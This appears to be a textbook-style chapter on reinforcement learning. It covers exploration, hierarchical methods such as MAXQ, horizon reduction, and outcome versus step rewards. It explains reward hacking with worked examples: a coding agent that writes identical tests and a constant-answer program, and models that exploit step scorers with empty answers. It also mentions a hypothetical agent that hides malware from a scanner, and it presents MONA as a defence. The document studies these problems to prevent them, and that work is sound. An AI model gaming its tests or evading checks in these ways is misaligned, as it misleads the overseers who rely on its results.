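The clearest sign of too little exploration is pass@1 rising while pass@64 or pass@256 falls on problems outside the training set. In a run by Chen and colleagues, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two harder tests from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent but lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Stopping after five passes would have reduced single-attempt accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

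Other signs are easier to check because they appear in the training data. In the same run, the share of training effort spent on problems answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16 to 64 per cent. Success on the training problems kept rising after accuracy on new problems had levelled off at about 72 per cent. In a game, the equivalent sign is that the agent stops gaining new achievements while getting faster at the ones it already has. Falling entropy is a weaker sign, because entropy should also fall when a model learns the right answer.

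An agent that explores too much scores lower in training than it could with what it has learned. An agent that has learned the whole chain but still acts at random 10 per cent of the time takes the correct action on 95 per cent of squares and so finishes only 36 per cent of its episodes. Turning off the random actions for a test raises that to 100 per cent. A large gap between the two scores means that the agent should explore less. For a language model, the developer can compare accuracy at the training temperature with accuracy at a lower one. Yue and colleagues found that their starting model got worse at temperatures above 1 because its text became less coherent.

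When an agent receives novelty bonuses, its task reward needs to be tracked separately. If the total reward rises while the task reward stays flat, the agent may have found something like the coin on square 1. It also helps to record whether discoveries recur. In the artificial-language experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, most of the shortcuts the model used late in training were ones it had found earlier. A second model, which learned by copying its own successful answers, also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid and it reused the valid ones less. Encouraging that model to explore more would have been the wrong remedy, because it struggled to tell good discoveries from bad ones.

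## Solving the whole task or splitting it into subtasks

A random agent needs about a million episodes to finish the 20-square chain from the previous section. If the designer knows that squares 6, 11 and 16 lie on the way and rewards the agent for reaching each of them, the chain becomes four stretches of five choices. A random agent completes a stretch once in 2⁵ = 32 attempts. If it reliably repeats the choices that led to its latest milestone, it fails about 31 times per stretch and finishes the chain in about 125 episodes.

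Hierarchical reinforcement learning builds on this idea. The designer, or sometimes the agent, divides a task into subtasks, each with its own goal and end point. But if the agent solves each subtask separately, it may no longer optimise the whole sequence, which is one of the two reasons to use reinforcement learning. How far it falls short depends on where the designer splits the task and how the agent uses the parts.

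### Options

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced options in the late 1990s. An option is a course of action, such as "walk to the end of the corridor", that the agent can choose as if it were a single action. It consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step.

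Because options last for different numbers of steps, the learning rule has to take their length into account. If an option runs for N steps and ends in state s′, the new estimate of its return is

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹R_N + γᴺ max Q(s′, o′)

where the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′. In the three-square corridor from the first section, the option "walk to the exit" earns 0, 0 and then 1. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 1, a single run gives it a value of 0.81 on square 1. Q-learning with single steps needed three passes to get there.

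In the simplest version, a programmer writes the policy for each option and the agent learns only when to use it. The agent is then limited to behaviour that some sequence of options can produce. Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, notes that keeping the ordinary actions available alongside the options allows the agent to still learn the best policy, but that the options may then slow learning rather than speed it up.

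### MAXQ

In Dietterich's own method, MAXQ, the programmer specifies when each subtask ends, which actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a number for how desirable each possible ending is. The agent learns each subtask's policy itself. The number is called a pseudo-reward because the agent uses it only to learn the subtask and doesn't count it towards the return of the whole task.

His main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. A passenger waits at one of four marked squares and wants to go to one of the four. Every action lowers the total reward by 1, a delivery raises it by 20, and trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place lowers it by a further 10. The whole task has two subtasks, Get and Put. Both use a third, Navigate, which drives to a given marked square.

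MAXQ also splits the values. The value of using subtask a within a larger task i is

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

where V(a, s) is the reward expected while a runs and C(i, s, a) is the reward expected from finishing i afterwards. Suppose the taxi is one move from the passenger, whose destination is seven moves further on. The move costs 1, which completes Navigate, and the pickup costs another 1. Delivery then brings 20 − 7 − 1 = 12. The total is −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10, and each term is stored with the subtask it belongs to.

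Storing values this way initially takes more memory, with MAXQ needing 14,000 entries for the taxi, compared with 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning. But the passenger's location is irrelevant to Navigate, and the passenger's destination is irrelevant to Get. Leaving out what is irrelevant to each subtask reduces MAXQ's total to 632.

Dietterich tested the method on a harder version of the task, in which a fifth of moves sent the taxi sideways and the passenger sometimes changed destination after the pickup. MAXQ reached the best performance its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, and Q-learning took roughly twice as long to reach the same level. When the subtasks could not ignore details of the state, MAXQ was slower than Q-learning. The speed-up therefore came from letting each subtask ignore some details, and a hierarchy whose subtasks all depend on the full state may bring no gain.

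### Three standards of optimality

When researchers call a hierarchical policy optimal, they can mean three different things:

- An optimal policy has the highest return of all policies.
- A hierarchically optimal policy has the highest return of all policies that the given hierarchy allows.
- A recursively optimal policy is the best for each subtask taken alone, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses.

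The taxi shows how the first two can differ. Suppose the passenger changes destination when the taxi is five moves from the old one. The new destination is also five moves from the taxi, but eight from the old destination. An optimal policy turns at once and needs five moves. Under the hierarchy, Navigate runs until the taxi reaches the old destination, so the trip takes 5 + 8 = 13 moves. More training can't remove this loss, because every policy that the hierarchy allows has to finish the first drive. In Dietterich's test, Q-learning was slower but eventually reached optimal performance, which strictly hierarchical MAXQ could not.

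Dietterich illustrates the difference between the second standard and the third with a room that has two doors. A robot has to leave the room and reach a goal in the next one, and each move costs 1. The goal is two moves beyond the upper door and six beyond the lower one. The hierarchy has two subtasks, "leave the room" and "go to the goal". The programmer gives both doors a pseudo-reward of 0, since either one gets the robot out.

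Suppose the robot starts three moves from the upper door and two from the lower.

| Door | Moves to the door | Moves from the door to the goal | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The exit subtask counts only the moves to the door, so the robot leaves by the lower one, and the trip takes eight moves instead of five. The robot solves both subtasks perfectly, and the hierarchy allows the better route through the upper door. The three extra moves come entirely from treating the two exits as equally good.

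Giving each exit a pseudo-reward equal to its true later value fixes this. These values are −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower, so in the exit subtask the upper door scores −3 − 2 = −5, the lower scores −2 − 6 = −8, and the agent chooses the upper. A rough guess at the values may not be enough. Pseudo-rewards of −2 and −4 also give the right answer from this starting point, but not from one that is five moves from the upper door and two from the lower. From there the upper door scores −7 and the lower −6, so the agent takes the lower door, although the full trip takes eight moves that way and only seven through the upper door.

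The programmer can rarely supply the true values in advance, because they are the returns the robot will get in the second room under a policy it hasn't learned yet. They also change whenever the goal moves. In 1995, Thomas Dean and Shieh-Hong Lin proposed starting with guesses, solving all the subtasks, using the results to correct the guesses, and repeating. Dietterich reports that this method reaches the best policy the hierarchy allows, but the repeated solving can take as long as solving the problem without a hierarchy.

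A remedy that takes less computation is to define "leave by the upper door" and "leave by the lower door" as separate subtasks and let the level above choose between them. For each door, that level adds the number of moves needed to reach it to the number needed to finish from there, then picks the smaller total, so it finds the five-move trip. This works well with two doors but not when a subtask has hundreds of possible endings.

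Badly chosen end points can lengthen the trip or even trap the robot in a loop. Suppose the robot can also move back into the first room, and a programmer ends the second subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the second room. When the robot is just inside a door, the quickest way to end that subtask is to step back out. The first subtask then sends it in again, and the cycle repeats for ever. Counting only the goal as success prevents this loop. Dietterich made mistakes of this kind in his own experiments and warns that they are hard to avoid in complex tasks.

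### Finishing a subtask or reconsidering at every step

The taxi that drives to an abandoned destination loses time because it finishes its current subtask. It could use the values it has already learned to choose again after every move. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) show that finishing every subtask causes two separate losses. The first occurs when the agent runs, because it continues a subtask that is no longer the best choice. The second comes from training, because an agent that expects to finish every subtask learns to prefer different subtasks from an agent that can switch partway through.

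Their example is a GridWorld, a small grid on which every move carries a penalty of 1. An obstacle fills the middle, leaving a left-hand route of 12 moves and a right-hand route of 14. Each subtask is to reach a square five moves away. Both routes include a special square that has a 50% chance of moving the agent further along. The jump on the left saves two moves, while the one on the right comes after the first move and leaves the agent only five moves from the goal.

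An agent that always finishes its subtasks gets no benefit from either jump. It lands beyond the square it was heading for, walks back to that square and then continues, so the left route still takes 12 moves and the right route 14. Training under this rule therefore teaches it to go left. If the same agent reconsiders at every step, it saves two moves on the left route half the time, and its average falls to 11.

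An agent trained to reconsider learns to go right. If the special square doesn't carry it forward, it steps off and back on to try again, which takes two moves. On average it needs one retry, so the trip takes 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 moves.

| How the agent was trained | How it runs | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| To reconsider at every step | Reconsiders | −8 |
| To finish each subtask | Reconsiders | −11 |
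| To finish each subtask | Finishes | −12 |
| To reconsider at every step | Finishes | −14 |

The ordinary method, in the third row, loses four moves, one because of how the agent runs and three because of how it was trained. The last row shows the risk of changing only the training. That agent takes the longer route to use a jump, then walks back from where the jump leaves it.

Liu and Jing prove that, in a two-level hierarchy, reconsidering never lowers an agent's expected return if its top-level policy is optimal for how the agent ran before. The guarantee can fail with more levels because the middle subtasks may have their own rewards.

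If an agent keeps dropping subtasks before they end during training, it gets little practice at finishing them. In Liu and Jing's experiments, agents that did this from the start learned poorly. Liu and Jing recommend having the agent finish its subtasks while it collects experience, but computing the top-level values as if it reconsidered its choice of subtask at every step. Once training is over, they recommend letting the agent reconsider.

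They tried this in a maze of four rooms with eight learned options. When a third of moves went to a random neighbouring square, ordinary agents needed 28.9 steps on average to reach the goal. The same agents needed 23.4 when they reconsidered, and agents trained for reconsidering needed 16.8. When a third of moves instead sent the agent to a random square anywhere in the maze, the figures were 131.3, 104.8 and 69.1.

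The gains varied more with simulated robots. Reconsidering raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 49 to 72 per cent in a task with random disturbances, but only from 92 to 94 per cent in the ordinary version. An agent gains most from reconsidering when random events often disrupt its plans. In a running task with two options, training for reconsidering changed the average return from 2,257 to 2,269, while individual runs varied by about 600.

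Dietterich had also found that reconsidering let the taxi perform optimally. A robot that reconsidered while travelling between landmarks in a maze still took about one move more than Q-learning's best policy. An agent that reconsiders also has to compare its subtasks after every move and needs good values in every state, whereas an agent that finishes its subtasks needs top-level values only where subtasks begin and end.

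### What splitting offers in return

A subtask that ignores what comes next can fail as the exit subtask did, but it can also be reused anywhere. Dietterich chose recursive optimality because it allows this reuse. Get and Put both use Navigate, with the same 400 entries. If the designer adds a fuel tank and a filling station, a new Refuel subtask can use Navigate as well. An exit routine that considered the goal in the next room would save three moves in the example, but the robot would have to relearn it for every new goal.

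Splitting the task also makes exploration easier by ruling out whole classes of useless actions. While Navigate runs, the taxi can't try to pick up or put down the passenger, and it can't start Put before it has completed Get. In Dietterich's experiments, every version of MAXQ did better than Q-learning at the start of training, including the version that learned more slowly in the end.

People can inspect a policy more easily when it consists of named parts. If the taxi fails to deliver its passenger, a log shows whether it was fetching the passenger or driving to the destination. A policy can be easier to inspect even when the agent chooses its own subgoals. Aichmüller and Geffner (2024), in *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to pick subgoals from the states that a short search could reach. One of their tasks was to deliver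 packages one by one to a target square. With a narrow search, the network used exactly two subgoals per package, which matches picking it up and then delivering it. With a wider search, it used one, which matches a completed delivery. Nobody had given the network these rules. The subgoals often made sense, although the network's internal workings remained hard to interpret.

The remaining argument for subtasks is that they shorten the horizon. In a task of 1,000 steps, an agent that plans in stretches of 50 steps makes 20 high-level choices, and each stretch is short enough to avoid most of the difficulties of long horizons described earlier.

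### A test with a billion recorded steps

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tests this argument on four simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm has to rearrange eight cubes. In two others, the arm presses buttons to solve a puzzle in which each press switches several lights. In the fourth, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. The agents learn only from recorded behaviour and have to reach goals the researchers chose.

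The researchers wanted to know whether more data alone would be enough, so they generated up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. They also made the tasks easier by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and by using recordings that covered the kinds of situation that came up in the tests.

None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Performance often stopped improving well below a 100 per cent success rate. Making one method's networks up to 35 times larger, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem. Longer training, larger batches and similar changes did not solve it either.

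The same methods did well with two cubes, which suggests that the recordings and the code were sound. It is weaker evidence that the task's length explains the poor results with eight, because eight cubes can also be arranged in far more ways than two. The researchers isolated length better with an artificial task, a combination lock, which has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row. Each state has one correct action, and a wrong action sends the agent back to the beginning.

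One experiment used a lock task to compare Q-learning that looks one step ahead with a version that adds up 64 rewards before it uses an estimate. With 4,096 states, the first has to pass value back through 4,096 estimates and the second through only 64. Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Its performance also fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks and slower learning made little difference.

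Looking several steps ahead substantially improved results on the robot tasks without using subtasks. A designer can therefore get part of the benefit of a shorter horizon without splitting the task. However, the method assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over each short stretch. If the recorded robot wandered after a good action, the method underrates that action.

Splitting the policy helped on a different set of tasks. The researchers trained one network to propose a subgoal some steps ahead and another to choose actions that lead there. With the eight cubes, no method without this split had any success. They then combined both ideas in SHARSA. The upper network proposes several subgoals like those in the recordings, a value function picks the best, and the lower network imitates recorded actions that led to similar subgoals. The agent picks a new subgoal at every step,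 so it doesn't lose performance by finishing outdated ones.

SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered all of them, even with a billion steps. The results support shortening the horizon when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, but they are less informative about agents that can collect new experience. The later experiments by Zhou, Dong and Kao, described in the section on horizons, also support training on nearby goals, most clearly for imitation.

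### Modules and end-to-end training in driving software

Designers of driving software face a similar choice, but they usually split the work by function instead of by time. In a modular system, perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses a path. Developers can train and test each module separately. In an end-to-end system, a single network turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking, and training adjusts the whole network at once.

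Dietterich's standards carry over quite well. The information that modules pass to each other limits what the whole system can do, just as a hierarchy limits its policies. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb will stay put with probability 0.9 and step into the road with probability 0.1. If the prediction module passes on only the most likely outcome, the planner treats the road as clear and drives on. If the penalty is 1 for slowing down and 1,000 for a collision, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. A better planner can't prevent this, because it never receives the 0.1. If the prediction module passes on probabilities, the planner can slow down.

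Training perception separately from driving adds a loss like the one in the two-door example. Suppose one detector misses 2 objects in 1,000, both pedestrians in the car's path, and another misses 10, all parked cars far from its route. The second detector makes the car safer despite its worse detection score. A developer who trains perception alone has to guess how much each kind of mistake matters for driving, much as Dietterich's programmer has to guess the value of each door.

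End-to-end training can in principle remove both losses, because it adjusts every part according to its effect on the driving. But it gets less information from each recording. A scene with 30 labelled objects gives a perception module 30 corrections, while the drive may produce a single score that doesn't show whether the system failed to detect a cyclist or detected one and misjudged the gap. Serious mistakes are also rare, so even a large collection of drives may contain few of them. When something goes wrong, engineers have no list of detected objects to check.

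Developers can combine the two designs by keeping the modules and their readable outputs but training them together, so that training on planning errors also adjusts the perception module. The planner can receive the perception module's internal signals as well as the list of objects, which reduces the information lost between modules. Object labels still provide frequent corrections, and engineers can still check what the system detected.

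"End-to-end" also doesn't mean that the system optimises a whole journey. A network that learns to copy human drivers can turn camera images directly into steering commands and still have an objective that covers only the next moment or two. It then has the weakness of imitation described earlier, where small errors add up over many steps. To optimise the whole journey, developers need a reward that covers all of it and a way for the system to practise, usually in a simulator.

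To find out which design drives better, a developer would have to give both the same sensors, data and computing power and test them on the same routes. A fall in crashes after a company changes its design is weak evidence, because the company has usually changed its data and the size of its networks at the same time.

### Deciding where to split and spotting a bad split

A designer can keep most of the advantages of splitting and limit the losses by working in this order:

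1. Train an agent on the whole task first, or on a smaller version of it, and let it look several steps ahead. If this works, there may be no need to split. If it doesn't, the result is still a baseline.
2. Look for points where many different histories lead to the same few situations. However the taxi reached the passenger, it ends Get on the passenger's square with the passenger on board, so the rest of the task doesn't depend on the route it took. A doorway is a good place to split for the same reason, provided there is only one. If there are several, make each a separate subtask or estimate what each is worth.
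3. List what each subtask can ignore, and check that its rewards don't depend on anything on the list. If the taxi loses 20 points when it runs out of fuel, a Navigate subtask that ignores fuel can't predict the loss. Dietterich's solution is to charge that penalty to the top level, which decides when to refuel. (The next section discusses rewards for single steps.)
4. Check the order of the subgoals. Aichmüller and Geffner require that no subgoal leads to a dead end, that the agent can't go round in a circle of subgoals, and that each one is easy to reach from the one before.
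5. Let the agent finish its subtasks while it collects experience, then compare finishing with reconsidering when it runs.

The comparison in the last step also tests the split with little extra work. If reconsidering improves the return a lot, the subtasks run on after they have stopped being useful, and retraining the agent for reconsidering may improve the return further. If reconsidering makes the return worse, the top-level values are probably poor in states where the agent rarely had to choose during training. Dietterich saw such a drop when he introduced reconsidering, but it disappeared with more practice.

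The designer can compute the return under each of the three standards on a version of the task small enough to solve exactly. In the two-door room the returns are −5, −5 and −8, so the hierarchy allows the best policy and the problem is how the exit subtask scores the doors. If the first two returns differ, as they do for the passenger who changes destination, the hierarchy excludes the best policy. Better subtask rewards can't fix that, so the designer has to move the boundaries between subtasks or let the agent interrupt them.

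For larger tasks, it helps to record how each subtask ended and how much reward the agent received afterwards. If runs through the upper door go on to lose 2 on average and runs through the lower door lose 6, the exit subtask shouldn't treat the doors alike. This comparison is fair only if the runs start from similar places or the designer sends the agent through each door at random for a while. Otherwise, the difference may come from where the runs began. Another warning sign is a subtask whose success rate keeps rising while the return of the whole task stays flat. If the same two subtasks alternate in the log without progress, the agent is probably in a loop like the one between the two rooms.

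## Rewarding the final outcome or each step

In the 20-square chain, a small reward for every correct choice cuts the search from about a million episodes to about 21. But rewards for progress can distract an agent. If it could move back and earned 0.1 for every move forward, eleven trips back and forth between two squares would earn 1.1, more than the reward of 1 at the end. The designer can prevent this by taking away 0.1 for every move back, because progress along a row of squares is easy to measure. Progress on a half-finished proof or program is much harder to measure, so the designer has to wait for the result or find someone who can judge the steps.

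### What the two rewards measure

An outcome reward scores only the final result. A step reward, or process reward, scores each step. Suppose a school buys 12 boxes of 8 pencils, gives away 20 pencils and divides the rest equally among 4 classes. A model has to work out how many pencils each class gets.

| Solution | Outcome reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 20 = 76, 76 ÷ 4 = 19 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
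| 12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 20 = 86, 86 ÷ 4 = 21.5 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 12 × 8 = 86, 86 − 20 = 76, 76 ÷ 4 = 19 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

With an outcome reward, the second solution gets no reward, although its first step is right. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) criticises outcome rewards for this. The third solution gets the full reward because its two mistakes cancel out, a problem that *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes.

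More samples help with the first problem. If eight solutions all begin with the correct multiplication and four of them reach the right answer, GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1 and the other four −1. The effects on the shared first step cancel, so training changes only the steps that differ. But more samples don't help if a flawed method reliably produces right answers, because the model earns the reward every time it uses that method.

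### From step labels back to final answers

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding final answers with rewarding individual steps on school mathematics problems. Rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers with fewer labels, but correct reasoning required feedback on the steps or a learned model that imitated such feedback. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people label individual steps in solutions to harder problems and released the labels as the PRM800K dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits them with showing that step-level supervision can improve reasoning.

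Developers use such marks to train a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a new solution. They can use it to pick the best of many answers. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on PRM800K and applied it to 1,024 answers per problem from another model. On a set of competition problems, a single answer was right 42.4 per cent of the time and the most common answer 57.4 per cent. The answer that the reward model ranked highest was right 62.6 per cent of the time.

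Paying people to mark each step is expensive, so developers also estimate how good a step is by having a model finish the solution many times from that point. If six of eight attempts succeed after step 1 and none succeed after step 2, step 2 probably contains a mistake. But a model can recover from a bad step or fail after a good one. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which labels produced this way were often worse than human ones.

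The Chinese company DeepSeek used outcome rewards to train the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Simple rules checked whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct or whether a program passed prepared tests. The model earned a second reward, with equal weight, for marking off its reasoning from its answer, but no reward depended on what the reasoning contained. During training, the first version, R1-Zero, went from solving 15.6 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition on a single attempt to solving 77.9 per cent.

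DeepSeek had found that models learned to exploit neural scorers during large-scale training. This is reward hacking, where a model earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Retraining the scorer to keep up would have required more computing power and complicated the process. The developers also suspected that human ideas about good reasoning would limit what the model tried. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they had tried scoring individual steps early on and given up, partly because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether one was correct.

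The outcome reward also had a drawback, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

### How models exploit step scores

Step scores work for picking answers but often fail in training. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the standard return, which adds up the rewards. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to each planning step and an average of −0.2 to each step that carries out the plan, because those steps can contain mistakes. Three planning steps and six working steps earn 2.7 − 1.2 = 1.5. Three planning steps alone earn 2.7, and twenty earn 18, so the model learns to plan without solving the problem. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) similarly warns that step feedback can produce needlessly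 long reasoning unless something constrains the solution as a whole.

Cheng and colleagues instead valued each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so extra planning did not raise its value. With the ordinary sum, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum, the best saved version scored 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on final answers alone, and training took about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

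Using the minimum only delayed the hacking. Around step 270, the model began to give empty answers or ones such as "Thank you." The scorer rated each step without information about whether more would follow, so it gave a harmless opening a high score. Every run that relied on step scores alone eventually failed in this way.

Giving the model the correct final answers to about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Most of that gain came from one test, on which the model scored 82.5 per cent instead of 60. On the other four tests it averaged 46.0, barely above the 45.3 from final answers alone. Two other models also did best with the combined rewards, beating final answers alone by 3.8 and 2.7 points. Those results are better evidence that combining the rewards helps.

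Outcome rewards are still the norm for language models in 2026, according to Yang and colleagues. Much current research tries to add step scores while keeping the final check reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) treats this as its central problem, because a learned step scorer can be biased, whereas an outcome reward is hard to hack when the checker is trustworthy.

Step scores are most useful when all the sampled answers are wrong, because GRPO then has nothing to learn from. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a step score to the outcome advantage, so the model can still learn which failures came closer. Fluent wrong solutions can get high step scores, so the method first subtracts the average score of wrong solutions. If that average is 0.7, a wrong solution that scores 0.8 gets a credit of 0.1. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning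 with Reward Models* (2025) lists similar methods for agents that search for information or use software tools.

### Hacking that takes more than one step

A good score for every step doesn't guarantee a good sequence. Suppose a coding agent writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. There are no other tests, so the program's reward is the share of those ten it passes. A rater scores the tests for correctness, and that score counts a tenth as much as the program's.

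Suppose also that the agent's honest attempts pass any given test 70 per cent of the time. It could instead write a program that always returns the same answer, but this would pass only one of ten varied tests. Or it could write ten copies of one trivial test. The copies are correct, but the rater finds them slightly odd and scores them 0.9 instead of 1.

| Tests | Program | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total |
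|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Honest attempt | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Varied | Constant answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Ten copies | Honest attempt | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Ten copies | Constant answer | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Compared with honest work, changing only the tests or only the program lowers the total, but changing both raises it to 1.09. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, where an undesired strategy earns a high return through two or more steps that are all necessary but not enough on their own. They distinguish it from single-step hacking, where one bad action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear.

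Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the hack because it credits the tests with all the reward that follows. Writing ten copies reduces the immediate reward by 0.01 but makes 0.30 more available in the next step. The designer could prevent this by giving the test score more weight, but in this example it would have to count more than three times as much as the program's score, instead of a tenth as much. To find the right weight, the designer would already have to know about the hack.

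Penalties for bad steps can even make hacking harder to notice. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software. If training penalises the agent whenever a scanner detects the software, it may learn to compress the code so the scanner misses it.

### How MONA changes the objective

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is easiest to understand as two changes to the ordinary objective, in which an agent in state s picks the action a that maximises

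r(s, a) + expected value of (γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for the current step and the bracket contains all later rewards. The first change removes the bracket:

r(s, a)

This is myopic training, which credits an action only with the reward for that step. It is the same as setting γ to 0. In the coding example, varied tests now earn 0.10, while ten copies earn 0.09. Given varied tests, an honest program then earns 0.70, while a constant answer earns 0.10. The agent earns 0.80 in total instead of 1.09, but the user gets an honest program instead of one that returns a constant answer.

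Myopia alone would also stop an agent from making useful preparations, such as the can-collecting robot's trips to the charger. The second change therefore adds an approval reward, in which an overseer estimates how useful the action will be later:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The overseer can be a person or another model. It may consider any number of steps ahead when judging an action, but it must not base its judgement on what actually happens afterwards.

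Suppose the overseer would itself run the robot by searching on a high battery and waiting on a low one. Under that policy, a high battery is worth 11.8 and a low one 10. If approval is the discounted value of the state to which the action is expected to lead, the choices on a low battery are:

| Action | Reward now | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Wait | 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
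| Recharge | 0 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

The agent recharges, although the overseer would have waited. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, assuming perfect optimisation, an agent trained on approval built from the values of an expert's policy does at least as well as the expert. If the values come from an optimal policy, the agent is optimal too. So MONA can improve on imitation, but the agent relies on the overseer's approval to account for long-term consequences.

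They also prove a theorem about incentives, using a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward in its objective. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's tests affect the program's score, which is part of the objective for writing the tests, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. With MONA, it has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the reward for that step, and the approval.

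The agent can therefore still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer. But the overseer can keep a multi-step hack from benefiting the agent without recognising it, as long as the preparation doesn't look more useful than honest work. The theorem also concerns incentives, so it doesn't guarantee behaviour. A preparatory step might earn approval by accident, or a model might hack because of habits from earlier training.

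The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. If it ran the finished program and approved the tests that led to high scores, ten copies would again be worth 1.09, and MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning. For the same reason, the overseer can't use step labels based on how often a model finishes successfully from that point. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that the overseer usually predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.

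Prediction can also reintroduce the hack. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Daniel Filan interviews Lindner, one of MONA's developers, and raises an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer may approve an action because its predicted result looks good, without noticing that the agent would get there by deception. Filan suggests that the risk is greatest when an overseer can foresee a high score but not the bad way the agent would earn it. Lindner agrees but thinks this is uncommon in human overseers. He considers it more plausible with a prediction market, where some traders might spot the hack and bet on the high score.

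### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tried the test-writing task with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. They built a set of short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, they told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this also affected what the model tried during training.

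In the first step, the model wrote ten tests. Another copy of Gemini scored each test, giving 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The scoring instructions did not include how well the tests covered the problem. In the second step, the model wrote a program, and its score was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score, as in the example above.

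The researchers trained the model ten times each with ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, using the same rewards. The test score served as the approval, so the only difference was whether the reward for the program also counted towards the reward for the tests.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent were writing better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string. The MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces.

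By about step 500, the ordinary agent was clearly hacking. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary agent settled on ten identical tests and a program that always returned the same value. It ended with higher measured rewards than the MONA agent but did worse on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. Agents of both kinds had tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

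The length penalty probably made the hack more attractive, since returning the list unsorted saves eight characters and so reduces the penalty by 0.016. The penalty was meant to discourage a different hack, in which the program lists the expected answer to every test. That hack takes a single step, so MONA isn't designed to stop it, and Lindner says it still happened sometimes.

The result also depends on the rater. If it had scored only correctness, ten copies of a correct test would have earned as much as ten varied ones, and myopic training would not have favoured either. Lindner suspects that the rater slightly favoured fuller tests despite its instructions, but the team never tested rewarding correctness alone. He defends the set-up as a fair model of a human reviewer, who would also find ten identical tests strange. Even so, the experiment shows that MONA can work when the overseer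 has at least a weak preference for honest preparation, but provides little evidence about cases where the preparation for a hack looks just as good.

### What MONA gives up

Short-sighted training can reduce performance when people can't understand the best strategy in advance. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably not have learned it, since no overseer would have seen its value. Filan, who follows computer Go, replies that strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. Lindner expects MONA could still produce strongly superhuman agents, because people can recognise good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves.

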